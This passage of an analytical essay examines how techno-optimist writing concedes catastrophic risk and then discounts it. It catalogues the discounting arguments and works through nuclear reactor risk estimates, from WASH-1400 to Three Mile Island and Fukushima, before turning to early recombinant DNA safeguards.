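# How techno-optimist writing acknowledges catastrophic risk and then discounts it

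## How a text can grant a catastrophic risk and then set it aside

Techno-optimist writers argue that technology is the main cause of human improvement and should be developed faster or with fewer limits. Over the past half-century, their popular books, essays and company statements have covered subjects including nuclear power, genetic engineering, scarce resources, nanotechnology, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI). Few deny that a powerful technology can go badly wrong. Many say outright that it could cause a catastrophe, then give a reason, here called a discounting argument, for giving that possibility little weight. Some discounting arguments have proved right, but an argument that is sound for one technology can fail for another.

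### What techno-optimists believe

In 2019 the journalist Brad Stone asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, about climate change. Bezos replied that with enough ingenuity and determination "you can invent your way out of any box". The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), treats that answer as a classic case of techno-optimism. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad.

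A strong techno-optimist believes that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one believes only that the good may prevail by a small margin, and that technology is an important but not decisive help. An argument for either view needs four premises: some facts about the present or future, some values to judge them by, the judgment that the good probably prevails by those values, and the claim that technology is a large part of the reason.

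Danaher works through five criticisms of this argument. The one he finds most serious is that nobody knows the relevant facts about technology more than a few years ahead, and he calls this criticism unassailable "in a sense". He replies that pessimists about the future lack the same knowledge, and that people who judge the present to be good can work to keep it that way. He gives up the strong forms of techno-optimism and defends a modest one, which holds that technology may help the good to prevail, that whether it does depends on what people collectively choose and build, and that believing this makes them more likely to do the work.

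The modest form of techno-optimism depends heavily on institutions. Danaher points out that markets select ideas that make a profit, democracies select ideas that please a majority, and regulators select ideas that comply with the rules, but none of them selects specifically for ideas that keep the good ahead of the bad. So a writer who adopts the modest form can't also assume that safety will come about on its own.

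The definition has a weakness, because a critic can object that someone who expects technology to make the world much better is plainly a techno-optimist, even if she has never asked whether good outweighs bad overall. Whether a society should welcome a technology depends on the whole spread of outcomes, including how likely and how large each one is. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of improving human life and a 20% chance of ending it. Someone who believes those odds could count as a moderate optimist in Danaher's scheme, since moderate optimism requires only that good be more likely than not to prevail. In ordinary speech, hardly anyone would call her an optimist. Defining optimism as the belief that the spread of outcomes is favourable handles this case correctly, and it is the better definition whenever catastrophe is possible.

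### Ordinary harm and catastrophic harm

Society can recover from most of the harm that technology does. When a boiler explodes, the victims' loss is real, but society can pay compensation, repair the damage, and build the next boiler with a better valve once investigators find the fault. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that a society, or humanity, might not recover. It differs from ordinary risk both in the number of deaths and in whether anyone would be left who could repair the damage and learn from it.

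In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which discusses the fear that social reform will backfire, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) explained well why ordinary harm is so often tolerable. He argued that when policymaking is repetitive and incremental, people can learn from recent experience and have a good chance of noticing and correcting a harmful tendency. Side effects also tend to be smaller than the main effect. Compulsory seat belts, for example, may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to raise the total number of fatal accidents. Hirschman later added in *The American Prospect* that no reformer can guard in advance against every danger, but that this should trouble us less once we notice that we cannot foresee the remedies either.

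This is a strong case for relying on resilience, the capacity to absorb and repair harm, rather than on prevention. But every part of it assumes that people will be able to try again after a failure. Unforeseen remedies help only if someone survives with the means to find and use them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records the opposite assumption, that an uncontrolled superintelligent system would do irreversible harm and leave no second chance. Whether that is true of AI is a question of fact, but if it is true of any technology, the appeal to trial and error fails for that technology.

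### The concession and the discount

Hirschman also described the pattern these texts share, though he found it among opponents of reform. He observed that because prevailing opinion values the reformers' goal, attacking it would fail, so opponents endorse it, sincerely or not, and then argue that the proposed action will not serve it. In techno-optimist writing, the shared goal is safety. The writer grants that safety matters and that a disaster could happen (the concession), then explains why the proposed restraint is unnecessary, useless or worse than the danger (the discount).

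Psychologists have tested whether conceding an objection makes a message more persuasive by comparing one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for a position, with two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against it. In the 1940s Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested both kinds on the subject of the war with Japan. The one-sided version worked better on people who already agreed, and the two-sided version worked better on people who did not. In the 1990s several researchers, including Daniel O'Keefe, pooled the experiments done since then and found that the effect depended on whether the message refuted the objection. Two-sided messages that did so tended to persuade better than one-sided messages, while those that left the objection unanswered tended to do worse.

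A text that concedes a risk and then discounts it is a two-sided message of the refuting kind, and any advantage it has over a one-sided message is unreliable. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) revisited O'Keefe's collection of 107 comparisons, with 20,111 participants. The average advantage of two-sided messages, expressed as a correlation on which zero means no difference, was −0.002. O'Keefe and Hoeken would expect 95% of similar future studies to fall between −0.277 and 0.273, so the next two-sided message might do noticeably better or noticeably worse than a one-sided one. Specifying the conditions did little to narrow such ranges. Across all the kinds of message they reviewed, 52 average effects were statistically significant under one stated condition, and for 49 of these the range still included both gains and losses.

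So admitting a danger does not reliably win agreement, and readers have little reason to be suspicious of a writer who admits one, since the writer may simply be telling the truth. How the writer then discounts the danger is more worth examining.

### What each argument attacks

A simple formula helps to sort the discounts:

expected harm = chance of the hazard × chance that defences fail × size of the harm

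The expected harm depends partly on how likely a hazard is, meaning a triggering event such as an accident or an attack, and on the chance that safeguards fail once it has begun. A society that holds the technology back gives up its benefits. Restraint also rarely removes the whole danger, so a fair comparison weighs those lost benefits against only the expected harm that restraint would avert.

In an invented case, a technology has a 1% chance per century of starting a disaster, defences fail one time in ten, and the disaster would kill 100 million people. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 million, or 100,000 deaths. Restraint that halves this harm saves 50,000 lives on average. If it also causes 80,000 deaths by delaying a medicine, it does more harm than good. If the chance of starting a disaster were 2%, the same restraint would save 100,000 lives on average, which outweighs those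 deaths. Nobody knows such chances to within a factor of two, which is one reason these debates last so long.

Each of the common discounting arguments goes after a particular part of this comparison.

| Argument | What its users claim | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | The disaster is too unlikely to matter. | Chance of the hazard |
| Natural precedent | Nature already does what the technology does, without disaster. | Chance of the hazard |
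| Symmetry | Every technology has risks, so this one needs no special treatment. | Chance and size together, by assuming both are of the usual order |
| Adaptation | Societies have coped with earlier dangers and will cope with this one. | Size of the harm |
| Defence | Protection will improve as fast as the means of attack or accident. | Chance that defences fail |
| Futility | Restraint cannot work, because someone else will build the technology. | Share of the harm that restraint averts |
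| Cost of delay | Waiting does more harm, through lost benefits, than the risk itself. | Benefits forgone |
| Critics' motives | The people giving the warning want status, money or attention. | No term; only trust in whoever supplied the numbers |

The arguments from natural precedent, symmetry and adaptation all rely on a reference class, the set of past cases from which a person estimates the probability of a new one. The conclusion often depends entirely on which set is chosen. Someone who groups a new technology with railways and electricity, as the investor Marc Andreessen's essays do with AI, will expect minor early problems, while someone who groups it with nuclear weapons will expect something different. The formula doesn't show which set is right. The adaptation argument also suffers from a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes could never have entered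 the record. Every society that can look back over its dangers has survived them, so the record would look reassuring even if the dangers had been severe.

One form of the defence argument is easy to miss because it sounds like common sense. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk, describes speakers who treat technology as powerful but morally neutral, attribute the harm to misuse by bad actors, and so present the risk as a problem for better technology to solve, for instance by being more secure. They may be right, but they are predicting that the better technology will arrive in time, and that prediction needs its own evidence.

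Attacks on motives are the weakest of the eight, because the chance of a disaster does not depend on why somebody mentioned it. People on all sides also make them. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* attributes talk of human extinction to men's anxiety about status, on the theory that smarter machines threaten their standing. Six others blame complacency and denial for delays to safety work, saying in part that some researchers avoid the subject because it unsettles them. Both diagnoses could be accurate whatever the size of the risk. Motive is a fair consideration only when a reader must take an estimate on trust.

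If the invented case involved all of humanity, some 8 billion people, instead of 100 million, the expected harm would be eighty times greater, even before counting anyone who would have lived later. The probability would then have to be eighty times lower to justify dismissing the risk on the same grounds. The average also becomes misleading, because it describes what a society can expect over many gambles, with gains from some covering losses from others, and a society that loses everything on one gamble cannot take the rest.

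### Cataloguing arguments, and what a catalogue cannot prove

The model for a list like this is Hirschman's book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which he was already writing when he gave the 1988 lecture. He sorted two centuries of objections to reform into three theses. Perversity is the claim that a reform will do the opposite of what was intended, futility that it will change nothing, and jeopardy that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Hirschman showed how closely these objections repeat. Edward Bulwer-Lytton wrote in 1833 that the English Poor Laws, which were meant to relieve distress, had become its main cause. Charles Murray wrote much the same of American welfare in 1984.

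Regulating a technology is a reform too, so opponents of regulation can use all three theses. But Hirschman's sixth chapter, on the stock arguments of progressives, fits more closely. One of those arguments is that history favours a policy, so resisting it is pointless. The futility argument about technology is nearly the same. Another, that disaster is upon us unless we act at once, is a habit of people who warn of catastrophe. In The American Prospect, Hirschman called this a kind of blackmail and advised reformers to drop it.

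Hirschman treated the frequency of an argument as a reason to suspect it. He held that opponents of reform claim perverse effects far more often than such effects occur, while granting that they "do show up here and there", and in the book he wrote of a "general suspicion of overuse". Aaron Haspel replied in *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* (2006), on the blog God of the Machine, that the three theses are too broad to support that suspicion, because without them an opponent has almost nothing left to say. A reader of the blog put this more precisely: a policy either works or does not, and either has fatal side effects or does not, and the three theses together cover every combination except success without fatal side effects. Anyone who objects to a policy because of its results, rightly or wrongly, will therefore use one of them.

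The reply applies equally to the eight arguments in the table. Anyone who thinks a risk is small enough to accept must believe that some term in the comparison is smaller, or some benefit larger, than the worriers suppose. A reader who finds a familiar discounting argument in a text therefore knows which claim to check, but not whether it is true. The political theorist John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, similarly observed that people can easily misapply these arguments, that the same arguments sometimes carry the most urgent warnings, and that suspicion of them will extend to the suspicious person's own beliefs. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), which looks at how critics use the three theses against recent reforms, finds that evidence sometimes supports them but that they are often speculation without evidence.

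Hirschman's own best refutation rested on the historical record, not on how often the claim was repeated. Conservative and radical commentators in Colombia used to say that a 1936 land reform had backfired completely, because landowners responded by evicting the tenants the law was supposed to turn into owners. People repeated this so automatically that Hirschman became suspicious. He checked the record and found that the law had achieved several useful things.

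A discounting argument deserves the same treatment, which mainly means asking whether its premises are true, whether its conclusion still follows if the harm is irreversible, and what happened afterwards. A danger with a one-in-ten chance of occurring usually won't occur, so its absence is only modest evidence that the optimists had the odds right. The evidence is weaker still when the warning led people to take precautions, because the precautions may have prevented the harm.

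## Nuclear power and the claim that disaster is too unlikely to matter

Anyone who calls a disaster too unlikely to matter needs an estimate of its probability, and nuclear engineers have worked harder than most to supply one. They began by estimating the damage. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, polled experts and put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year of operation. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact odds.

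Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the AEC tried in the mid-1960s to better estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. One contractor, working from little data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

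### Two advocates who granted the danger

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that every technology kills some people and that a society's past behaviour shows how many deaths it will accept for a given benefit. He drew curves of acceptable risk from accident and disease records, and concluded that people tolerate risks they choose, such as skiing, about a thousand times more readily than risks others impose on them. He calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. Wellock quotes him asking regulators "How safe is safe enough?" and complaining that over-cautious experts had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs".

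Starr asked a good question, but he was comparing two different kinds of number. Insurers can count road deaths, whereas his figure for nuclear power was a forecast, because no commercial reactor had yet had a serious accident. People's past tolerance of a danger is also weak evidence that they consented to it, since they may not have known about it or been able to avoid it.

Until 1966, engineers counted on the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, to hold in any radioactivity. Then experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the shell. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that advocates could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was so unlikely that reactors still counted as safe.

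In a 1971 lecture, published in *Science* the next year as *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, Weinberg said that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible and almost clean source of energy, and in return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were quite unaccustomed to. More than twenty years later, he set out the same terms in a sequel, translated into Japanese as *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996).

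Starr treated a reactor's safety as a figure an analyst could look up and compare. In Weinberg's view, the probability of a disaster stays low only as long as people keep inspecting and maintaining the reactor and paying attention, so an estimate that is right today may be wrong in thirty years even if the reactor itself has not changed.

### Building a probability out of parts

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to properly calculate the odds of a serious reactor accident. The work took three years, about 60 people and some $4 million. Congress abolished the AEC before it was finished, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number.

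Rasmussen's team could not measure the rate of core melts, because American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years and none had melted its fuel. That record ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 70 per reactor-year, so the team had to build its estimate from the failure rates of parts.

It used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken coolant pipe, and splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. A fault tree supplies the probabilities for the splits. It starts from a failed system and works backwards to the pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes that could have caused it, whose rates engineers can estimate from experience. If two parts must both fail to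 cause the system failure, the analyst multiplies their chances. If either failure is enough, the analyst adds them to get the approximate chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which would be enough, and each fails one time in 100. Both depend on a valve that sticks one time in 1,000. The pumps fail together one time in 10,000, so with the valve included, the cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000. A pipe break followed by a cooling failure therefore melts the core about once in 900,000 years.

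The team defined thousands of such sequences, using two plants as models, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Together, the sequences gave a rate of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team then ran 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population to estimate deaths, and estimated that the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody.

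The executive summary compared these results with other risks. Someone living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. With 100 reactors running, the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

Those comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A footnote explained that the team had no figures for the delayed deaths that fires or explosions cause. But for an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, another table in the same summary lists 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if the rate held for thirty years. The same accident counts as fewer than ten deaths in the comparison with meteorites.

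The presenter Jim Lehrer simplified the study's findings further in *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television debate on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He told viewers that Rasmussen had put the chance of "a serious nuclear accident" at about once in a million years, the same as that of a meteor hitting a city. A core melt is certainly a serious accident, and Rasmussen's team had estimated that one was 5,000 times more likely than that. On the same programme, Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study had been useful in passing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident.

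### The Lewis review

Udall had already asked for a review of Rasmussen's study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They credited Rasmussen's team with showing how much small coolant leaks and human error contributed to the danger, and complained that the NRC had done too little about either.

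The reviewers were much harder on the numbers, judging the margins of error "greatly understated" because the data were thin, the team could not quantify failures with a shared cause, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. They found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly. They also thought the executive summary described the report poorly and lent itself to misuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, quotes them calling some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticizing the summary's "soothing tones".

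Lewis's group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often made pessimistic assumptions, as regulators do, and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, but it had also left things out. Lewis told the television audience that his review made the safety of nuclear power less certain but did not show it to be less safe than people had thought.

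This kind of uncertainty matters to a decision even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one in 2,000, one in 20,000 or one in 200,000. The middle value is Rasmussen's, but the average is about one in 5,400, nearly four times higher, because the highest rate raises the average far more than the lowest rate reduces it. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) who reviewed the draft thought it had roughly halved the accident probabilities by using middle values instead of averages. But they also thought pessimistic assumptions elsewhere had made the core-melt estimate substantially too high, and they agreed that the overall risk was very low.

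The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), the transcript of a December meeting, records a staff member telling the commissioners that colleagues could not agree on what Lewis's group had said in its review, and that people seemed to have read their own earlier views into it. On 18 January 1979 the commissioners agreed on a statement, which their chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. They withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but they still supported wider use of the method.

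The study had mattered more in public argument than in licensing. A staff survey that NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing panel that March found many mentions of the study but only three cases that needed reconsidering. It was still unclear what the NRC's confidence in reactors rested on. Four days after the withdrawal, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, urged his fellow commissioners to publish their basis for licensing reactors, which he expected to rely heavily on the safety record. The record was good but still far too short to show that core melts were as rare as one in 20,000.

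### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the withdrawal, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania. In *WASH-1400*, a history written for the NRC, Bartel (2016) describes what followed. The backup pumps delivered no water because of a maintenance error. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed. Coolant escaped through the valve, the operators misread what was happening and shut down the main coolant pumps, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public.

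The Three Mile Island accident was a small coolant leak made worse by operator error, the combination that Rasmussen's team had flagged and the NRC had neglected. Most engineers at the time worried about the sudden break of a very large pipe, which the team had found to matter less. The team had also expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, as happened here. Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group, said decades later that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

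The accident still cast doubt on the core-melt estimate. American reactors had run for fewer than 250 reactor-years since the study came out. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1%. Either the country had been unlucky or the true rate was higher than the estimate, and one accident was not enough to tell which.

The Three Mile Island accident changed how regulators treated remote possibilities. The Atomic Energy Commission had left the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews because it did not consider accidents with odds of one in 100 million credible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* revised that policy, citing the accident. Weinberg wrote in *Nuclear Energy* that he had been "comfortable with the record of nuclear energy" before the accident,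 although he had worried for years about where the plants were and who ran them.

### Core melts expected and observed

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, that should have produced about one core melt. Five reactors have had one: Three Mile Island 2, Chernobyl 4 in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The comparison depends on how one counts them, for example whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

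| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, with Chernobyl | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Reactors, without Chernobyl | 4 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| Accidents, with Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |

The last column assumes that core melts happen independently, but the three at Fukushima plainly did not, so the rows that count accidents give a fairer test. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet graphite design without a Western-style containment building. The bottom row, which excludes Chernobyl, is therefore the right test of the team's estimate. It shows a rate about twice the prediction, a difference that chance could easily explain. An estimate of how often core-melt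 accidents happen worldwide should include Chernobyl. That gives one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or about one every sixteen years with roughly 420 reactors running.

All these counts leave out smaller fuel melts, such as those at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. They also rest on very few events. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the predicted core-melt probability with the record of commercial and US Navy reactors and concluded, five years before the Chernobyl explosion, that the prediction could not be an underestimate.

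The estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was therefore probably somewhat low, but it was within a factor of five on any of these counts. Few forecasts of a kind of event that had never happened have been as accurate. It was the meteorite comparison, not this estimate, that made nuclear disaster sound negligible, and that comparison relied on much smaller probabilities for much worse accidents.

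### When safety systems fail together

Very small probabilities usually come from multiplying several modest ones, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Bartel's example is two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. In the invented plant above, the two pumps failed together one time in 10,000. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, they fail together about one time in 1,000. Adding a third identical pump with the same weakness hardly helps.

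Rasmussen's team knew about such common causes and tried to allow for them. Those from outside the system are the hardest to include. In March 1975, a few months before the study appeared, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around the electrical cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once. The operators then found other ways to cool the reactor, so Lewis and colleagues cited Browns Ferry as evidence that the study underestimated how well people can respond to an accident.

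Earthquakes are the obvious common cause, and the AEC's reviewers thought the draft's treatment of them "too shallow". The team had estimated a yearly chance of between one in 10,000 and one in a million that an earthquake would exceed a plant's design limit, and a chance of between one in 10 and one in 100 that an earthquake at that limit would lead to a core melt. It concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk. But multiplying the highest estimates gives one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the study's final estimate for all causes combined.

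On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima plant off from the electricity grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the sea wall and flooded most of the backup generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down over the next few days, all because of the same tsunami. If each had instead faced an independent one-in-20,000 chance of melting down that year, the chance of all three doing so would have been one in 8 trillion.

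Budnitz is right that Rasmussen's team had identified loss of all power as a danger. However, the team's trees described one reactor at a time and did not show how a single event could cause it at several neighbouring reactors. Reactors 5 and 6 at the same site survived because one generator stood higher up and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Wellock records a related argument from the 1960s, when General Electric wanted to rely on emergency cooling with many backups. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that the company was overlooking the value of lines of defence "which differ in nature and in objective".

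The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant, also had a warning in 2008, when its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. Managers ordered further study instead of building defences. Weinberg had said that nuclear power would require unusual vigilance, and a fault tree for pumps and valves does not include the probability that managers will set aside an inconvenient calculation.

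### When the calculation itself is wrong

Common causes are one way for a risk estimate to go wrong. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument that a disaster has some tiny probability gives the probability only if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, then

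P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The probability of disaster is the sum of two terms. The first is the calculated probability times the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, times the chance of a flaw. Experts make mistakes in theories, models and arithmetic more often than one time in a billion, so when the calculated probability is extremely small, the second term tends to be much larger than the first. One of the paper's examples is the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. It did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

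Around 1970, reactor makers had to estimate the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down when a routine fault required it. General Electric put them below one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought one in 1,000 was reasonable, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. Suppose an outsider is 99% sure that General Electric's analysis is sound and would accept the AEC's figure if it is not. The outsider should then put the odds at roughly one in 100,000, about 4 billion times the company's figure, because almost all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the analysis is wrong (0.01 × 0.001).

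The same test applies to Rasmussen's results. If there is a 1% chance that the core-melt estimate is badly wrong, and the true rate in that case is one in 1,000, the combined estimate rises only from one in 20,000 to about one in 17,000. The team estimated the chance of an accident that quickly kills 1,000 people at one in 100 million per reactor-year. If there is a 1% chance that this is badly wrong, and the true figure in that case is one in 100,000, the combined estimate is eleven times higher. A fair amount of doubt therefore changes the core-melt estimate little, but it can greatly increase probabilities as small as those in the meteorite comparison.

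A critic could object that this reasoning would let anyone inflate any danger, however fanciful, by pointing out that the reassurance might be mistaken. The objection is partly right, because someone still has to estimate how likely the disaster would be if the argument for safety failed, and that probability may be tiny for a danger that no known process could cause. But there was no reason to think it was tiny for reactors, which had shutdown systems that sometimes failed and fuel that could certainly melt. Independent evidence of safety helps, since all of it would have to be wrong, but calculating the risk to more decimal places with the same model does not.

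### Deaths per unit of energy

Advocates of nuclear power have a better argument that doesn't depend on forecasting rare events, which is to compare the deaths each energy source has caused with the electricity it has produced. Hannah Ritchie's compilation for Our World in Data gives about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 18.4 for oil, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year, including industrial use. Most of the deaths from coal, oil and gas come from air pollution during normal operation.

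The nuclear figure includes a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from Fukushima, nearly all from the stress of evacuation. The Chernobyl number is disputed because nobody can distinguish the cancers caused by low doses of radiation from the far greater number that would have occurred anyway. In 2006 a report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 eventual cancer deaths. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a quarter of the figure for gas. The biologist Alexey Yablokov and colleagues put the toll at nearly a million. Reviewers criticised them for blaming radiation for general increases in mortality, but even a toll that high would put nuclear power at about 10 deaths per terawatt-hour, well below coal.

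Ranking nuclear power below coal in deaths therefore doesn't depend on trusting Rasmussen, and ranking it below gas requires rejecting only the most extreme estimate for Chernobyl. The comparison also matters when deciding whether to close working plants, because more people can die if coal replaces them.

Counting deaths per terawatt-hour misses most of the harm Fukushima did to the roughly 150,000 people who left their homes. The measure is also an average over accidents that have already happened, which may not include the worst possible one. An accident would have to kill about 280,000 people to make nuclear power's record as bad as that of gas. That is far more than the 3,300 early deaths in the worst case that Rasmussen's team reported, even with many thousands of later cancers added. The margin is smaller if the measure is disruption. During the Fukushima crisis Shunsuke Kondo, the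 chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, prepared a worst-case scenario for the prime minister in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres from the plant, a radius that includes Tokyo. Deaths per terawatt-hour would have reflected such an evacuation only through the people who died in it.

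## Genetic engineering and the claim that nature already does it

Norman Rasmussen's team could estimate the risk of reactor accidents from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. The biologists who learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s had no such figures, because nobody had yet observed a bacterium carrying a gene from a mouse or a tumour virus. Some of them relied instead on evidence from nature. They argued that bacteria had exchanged and absorbed foreign DNA since long before laboratories existed, so if this could start a catastrophe, it would already have done so.

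### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist typically cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA separate from the main chromosome, and inserts a piece of DNA from another organism. A bacterium that takes in the altered plasmid copies it whenever it divides. The inserted piece is usually no longer than one gene, while the bacterium has thousands of its own.

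In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to link bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students was interested in growing the virus's DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg to object to the plan. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". That summer, at a school in Sicily, Berg and about eighty others debated the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg put off moving the virus's DNA into bacteria.

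Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would sacrifice some worthwhile research. Researchers could still build a plasmid with several antibiotic resistances if plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.

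According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume the research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out their agreed principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

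They sorted experiments into four levels. Experiments with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature went into the lowest, which required little more than wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. Combining DNA from species that don't ordinarily exchange genes required at least the next level up. Most work with DNA from warm-blooded animals required a higher level than that, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses, and experiments with highly dangerous pathogens or toxin genes had to wait. So from the start, the rules used natural precedent as a reason to relax precautions for particular experiments.

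In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required biological containment. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. Riskier ones required K-12 with added defects, such as sensitivity to sunlight and bile, so that it would die if it escaped.

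### The argument from natural exposure

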